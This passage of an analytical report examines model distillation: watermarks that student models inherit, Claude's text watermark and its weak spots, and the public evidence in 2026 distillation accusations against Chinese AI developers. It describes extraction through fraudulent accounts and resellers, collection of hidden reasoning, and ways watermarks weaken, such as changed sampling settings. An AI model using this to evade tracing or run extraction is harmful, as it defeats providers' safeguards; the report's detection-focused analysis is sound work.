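Δ(t) = q(t) · (g(t) − L)

where g(t) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. The provider multiplies Δ(t) by a strength λ and adds the result to the teacher's score for that token. The formula approximates how much training on the token would raise the proxy's probability of producing green tokens.

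Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.50, "thus" 0.40, "hence" 0.09 and "ergo" 0.01, and the green tokens are "so" and "ergo". L is then 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. The adjustment is about 0.245 for "so", −0.204 for "thus", −0.046 for "hence" and 0.005 for "ergo". An ordinary green-list watermark would boost "so" and "ergo" equally, although "ergo" would usually be an odd choice.

To test a suspect, the provider has it continue n different passages and finds the share g of next tokens that are green. The p-value is at most

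p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With half the vocabulary green, a share of 52% over 10,000 passages gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues compared the two watermarks on school mathematics problems, setting their strengths so that the teacher was about equally accurate with either. They trained 100 students on answers with each watermark and another 100 on unmarked answers. In the most realistic case, the student differed from the proxy and the provider could see only the student's text. At a threshold that flagged none of the students trained on unmarked answers, their method caught 55% of the students trained on its answers, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. Because only 100 students were trained on unmarked answers, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence.

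At these settings, the teacher answered only 67% of the problems correctly with the new watermark and 66% with the ordinary one. A weaker setting of the new watermark left accuracy at around 80%, while a stronger one reduced it to around 40% and made the answers more repetitive. Few customers would pay for answers this inaccurate, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only traffic that looks like extraction. The provider would then have to recognise extraction as it happens, which is often difficult. The thief would also get a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the signal weakened as the marked share fell.

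Hwang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when an owner trains a watermark into the model's own weights so that stolen weights still carry it. They repeated an earlier experiment that put the watermark only in French text. Accuracy on French tests fell only from 64% to 61%, but a language model's quality ratings for French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Halving the watermark's strength still more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model. Halving it again made the watermark too weak to detect reliably.

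Their remedy is to favour green tokens only when the model already scores them nearly as high as its first choice. This weakens the signal in each answer, but an owner testing a whole model, unlike someone checking a single essay, can add up the evidence from many answers.

### The watermark in Claude's text

Anthropic now watermarks the text its Claude models write. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 have marked their text from the start, and the company is adding marks to earlier models. The marks apply worldwide, including to answers from the API and cloud partners.

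Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When two words such as "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, the key and a few preceding words determine which one Claude uses. Anthropic reports no effect on quality. It introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch distillers, but students trained on Claude's answers might still inherit it. *Watermark Basins* tested students of a SynthID-marked teacher much smaller than Claude. The gradient test detected all 50 students at the 0.1% level when the key used one preceding token, and 78% when it used three.

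Many answers carry little or no watermark. A provider can't go back and mark text it sold before it started watermarking, so a model trained on that text can only be traced by other means, such as fingerprints. Code and factual answers carry a weaker watermark because they allow less choice of words. For six older Claude models, including Opus 4.5, Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes the temperature or other sampling settings, which a thief using the API could easily do.

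A student can also learn from a teacher that only scores its attempts, without seeing any of the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts a watermark into those scores. The mark then appears in the form of the student's answers and the way it solves problems. It remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than further training did.

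### What a matching key proves

The p-value is valid only if the provider chose the key before seeing the suspect's results. Among 1,000 keys, one always ranks first, so a dishonest provider could accuse anyone by claiming afterwards that the top-ranked key was its own. A timestamped commitment to the key would prevent this. Old answers saved by customers could also show which key the provider had used.

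Even if the provider is honest about its key, a match shows only that the suspect model was trained on marked text. The model's developer may never have queried the provider, because customers publish marked answers on web pages and in public datasets. Anthropic points out that people also use Claude to proofread and translate their own writing.

The amount of marked text helps distinguish these cases. With a three-token key, the gradient test did no better than chance when at most 10% of a student's 1,900 training answers carried the mark, and detected over 90% of students at the 1% level when at least 75% did. The test would therefore probably not flag a developer whose model was trained on a little marked text from the web. But a developer who fine-tuned a model on a public collection of marked answers could be indistinguishable from a thief.

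Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer, organisation or conversation. A provider would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that the developer of a suspect model bought the answers.

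## What evidence providers used in the distillation cases of 2026

When US companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation in 2026, their public evidence was mostly about accounts and requests. In February, Anthropic's announcement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

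In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to collect protected reasoning, which its models don't show to users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures for that case.

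The table shows the evidence disclosed in each case. For the advisory, it covers the general findings and the accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

| Evidence | Anthropic | US agencies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | About 24,000, some traced to particular staff | Premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers | 15,000 suspicious users |
| Payment or network links | Shared payment methods, IP addresses, common infrastructure | Requests sent through resellers and cloud providers | None given |
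| Request patterns | Repetitive prompts, coordinated timing, focus on valuable skills | Models queried and skills sought | 16,000 prompts that fitted an extraction pattern |
| Intelligence | Other companies saw the same actors | The agencies' findings, without their sources | None given |
| Test of a suspect model | None | None | None given |

### Anthropic's evidence about who sent the requests

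Anthropic's announcement gives the most detail. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic, and some shared payment methods. Anthropic says request metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff.

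If Anthropic's description is accurate, it has good evidence of who was behind the requests. However, it published its conclusions without the IP addresses, metadata or payment records, so outsiders can't check them. The support from other companies is also hard to weigh because Anthropic doesn't name them or say which campaigns they saw.

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models.

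The content of the requests gives some evidence of their purpose. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which is useful for reinforcement learning. Others asked for step-by-step reasoning to go with a finished answer. Any researcher might send one such request, but a large coordinated set looks much more like an attempt to build training data.

The MiniMax case comes closest to connecting requests with a product. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic could have tested the finished MiniMax model against Claude's answers to the campaign's requests, but it reported no such test in its announcement. The "behavioral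 fingerprinting" Anthropic mentioned there looks for suspicious patterns in API traffic and doesn't examine suspect models.

Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), the report's total was nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

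### What request logs leave open

A provider's logs can show which account sent a prompt, when it was sent and what answer the account received. With payment and network records, the provider may also be able to identify the company behind the account. But the logs end when the answer leaves the provider's servers, so they can't show whether the customer kept it or trained a model on it.

A competitor may buy many answers for reasons other than distillation, such as comparing the provider's model with its own. The advisory accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude, but also says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its own software. That use may also break Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation. A count of MiniMax's exchanges could include both kinds of use unless Anthropic separates them.

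Resellers make the counts even less certain. Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that attributes all the requests from such a network to one company will overstate that company's use.

The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of their effect on a model. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 requests. That could be plenty for fine-tuning, since researchers have produced recognisable student models from about 1,000 answers. But a developer could collect millions of answers and reject most of them, or use them to train a model it never releases.

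The agencies argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, but request counts can't establish that. The agencies would need evidence from inside the companies, or experiments showing how much worse the models would be without the answers. They may have such evidence, but their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot don't include it.

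### The advisory's dates for DeepSeek

The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't exist for most or all of that period.

| Model | Developer | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 |
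| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September 2025 |

The original V3 and R1 therefore can't have learned from either model. The end of September is too late to count as the middle of the year, though August arguably does. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, also came out after R1, in February 2025.

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 in the spring of 2025 and kept the V3 name for further releases up to V3.2 in December. Some of the later V3 releases could have been trained on GPT-5's outputs, and V3.2 could have been trained on outputs from both source models. R1's update in May 2025 came too early for either. Even if the agencies meant the later V3 releases, the period in the advisory would have to be longer.

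DeepSeek may still have queried these models, but the mistake means that a reader can't use the advisory to work out which answers could have gone into which version of a DeepSeek model. That would require the dates of the requests and the exact version of each model, which the advisory doesn't give for DeepSeek.

The dates matter especially for R1, because its release in January 2025 drew so much attention to distillation. Only some of the GPT-4 family on the list were available before then. DeepSeek has denied that R1 copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, and the later models on the advisory's list are not evidence either way.

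### Moonshot and the timing of Kimi K3

The advisory also accuses Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, which would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days.

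Xian makes a good argument that Moonshot did not build K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, since two weeks is far too short to collect the data and train such a model from scratch. But developers usually fine-tune a model near the end of its training, and could add new answers then. In the experiments by Rawat and colleagues, 32 examples were enough to link a small student to its teacher. K3 could therefore have learned something from Fable 5, though probably not most of its abilities.

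The reply also doesn't address older Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been querying for months. Anthropic's logs could narrow the dispute over Fable 5 by showing how many Fable 5 answers Moonshot had received before K3's launch, but the advisory doesn't give that number.

OpenAI's case also has a timing problem. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. Most of this growth came after K3's launch, so the reasoning collected then can't have helped to train the version that Moonshot launched, though it could have helped to train a later one.

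OpenAI cautiously described the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation". It said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it didn't know whether all of it was related. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is plausible, since publishing the signs that exposed an account would help the next operator avoid them, but outsiders still have only OpenAI's word that Moonshot was involved.

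*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one relevant OpenAI experiment, a November follow-up in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. These were OpenAI's own students, so the result shows why someone would want the reasoning, but not that Kimi or any other suspect learned from it.

### Denials and independent doubts

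The Chinese government rejected the accusations before the advisory appeared. The White House said in an April memo that the US government had information about "industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly based in China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. More official statements add little to the case unless each has its own evidence, and some may rely on the same reports from the companies.

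Shen reports that several independent experts also objected to the July accusation against Moonshot, calling it "political" or "reckless" and complaining that officials had not justified it. Their criticism was fair at the time, because Kratsios had made the accusation in a social media post. Even OpenAI was more careful about K3 than the White House. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

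Outsiders have looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. The Stack describes research suggesting that some open-weight models might have learned from the hidden reasoning of proprietary ones, but quotes the caveat that "there's no proof". Style tests found that Moonshot's recent Kimi models resemble Claude, but this doesn't prove distillation either, because the models could have picked up the resemblance from text on the web.

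Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in the outcome. They compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic's announcement cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The accused companies have an obvious reason to deny wrongdoing. These motives don't settle what happened, but they make independently checkable evidence more valuable.

### What an accuser has to prove

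Anthropic and the US agencies both accept that distillation can be legitimate. Whether a particular case is wrongful depends on how the developer got the answers and what it had agreed to.

Unauthorised access is the easiest claim to prove. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If it can show that a Chinese company used fraudulent accounts, it has shown a breach of its access rules, whatever the company did with the answers. Request logs and account records may be enough to prove this.

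A provider that claims a customer broke a ban on training competing models has to show that the customer accepted the ban and used the answers to train such a model. A ban on collecting answers in bulk would be easier to enforce than a ban on training with them. A contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it, so a developer that bought answers from a reseller may argue that it never accepted the provider's terms.

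US officials have also accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property, which is a different claim from breach of contract. The experts in Shen's article replied that a model's output is not copyrighted. If they are right, an accuser would need another legal basis, such as trade secret law. Showing that K3 trained on Claude's answers would not by itself prove theft in the legal sense.

Some of the distillation described in the advisory may have been lawful. The advisory lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, and OpenAI has published that model's weights under a permissive licence. Anyone can run it on their own computers, without an account, and train another model on its answers. A test that found GPT-oss's style in Kimi would not be evidence of wrongdoing. Such a result might also give Moonshot an innocent explanation for any resemblance between Kimi and OpenAI's closed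 models.

### How logs and model tests could support each other

The logs lack evidence that training took place, which a test of the suspect model could supply. The logs could in turn make the test more reliable, because the investigator would not have to guess which subjects the customer asked about or which version of the provider's model answered. Chen and Du designed their likelihood test for this situation. CyberScoop describes Kimi as open-source, so an investigator should also be able to get the token probabilities that such tests need.

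Logs also make a positive test result more credible, because the provider no longer has to pick its suspect from the whole market. Suppose that, based on the logs, there is an 80% chance that a company trained its model on the provider's answers. If a test catches 80% of models trained this way and wrongly flags 5% of independent models, a positive result would raise that chance to about 98%, and a negative result would lower it to about 46%. A provider should therefore report a negative result, since it considerably weakens the accusation.

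This calculation assumes that "independent" models include those that learned the provider's style from the web or from another company's student model. Existing tests have trouble with such models, but a provider with complete logs could try a more specific comparison. For each prompt in a suspicious account, it could generate a fresh answer using the same model version and settings that produced the original. If the suspect model has no connection with the answers the customer received, it is equally likely to give the higher probability to the original answer or the fresh one.

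Suppose the suspect prefers the delivered answer for 5,200 of 10,000 prompts. A model with no connection to those answers would prefer them at least that often only about three times in 100,000. A general resemblance to the provider's style can't explain the result, because both answers have that style. As with the order test, the p-value comes from a random choice, here the sampling of each answer.

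The comparison could easily miss a real student model. The customer may have paraphrased the answers, or the student model may reproduce too little of their exact wording. For requests like DeepSeek's, where Claude only graded other text, the student may never have trained on Claude's words. In these cases, a negative result would be weak evidence that no distillation took place.

A positive result would need checking too. The customer might have published the answers, and a third company might have trained on them. A dishonest provider could also replace some delivered answers with fresh ones that the suspect model happens to prefer. An honest provider could prevent this suspicion by making a timestamped commitment to its logs before the suspect model's release, as Liu and colleagues recommend for fingerprints. An independent examiner could then run the comparison, so the provider wouldn't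 have to publish its customers' prompts.
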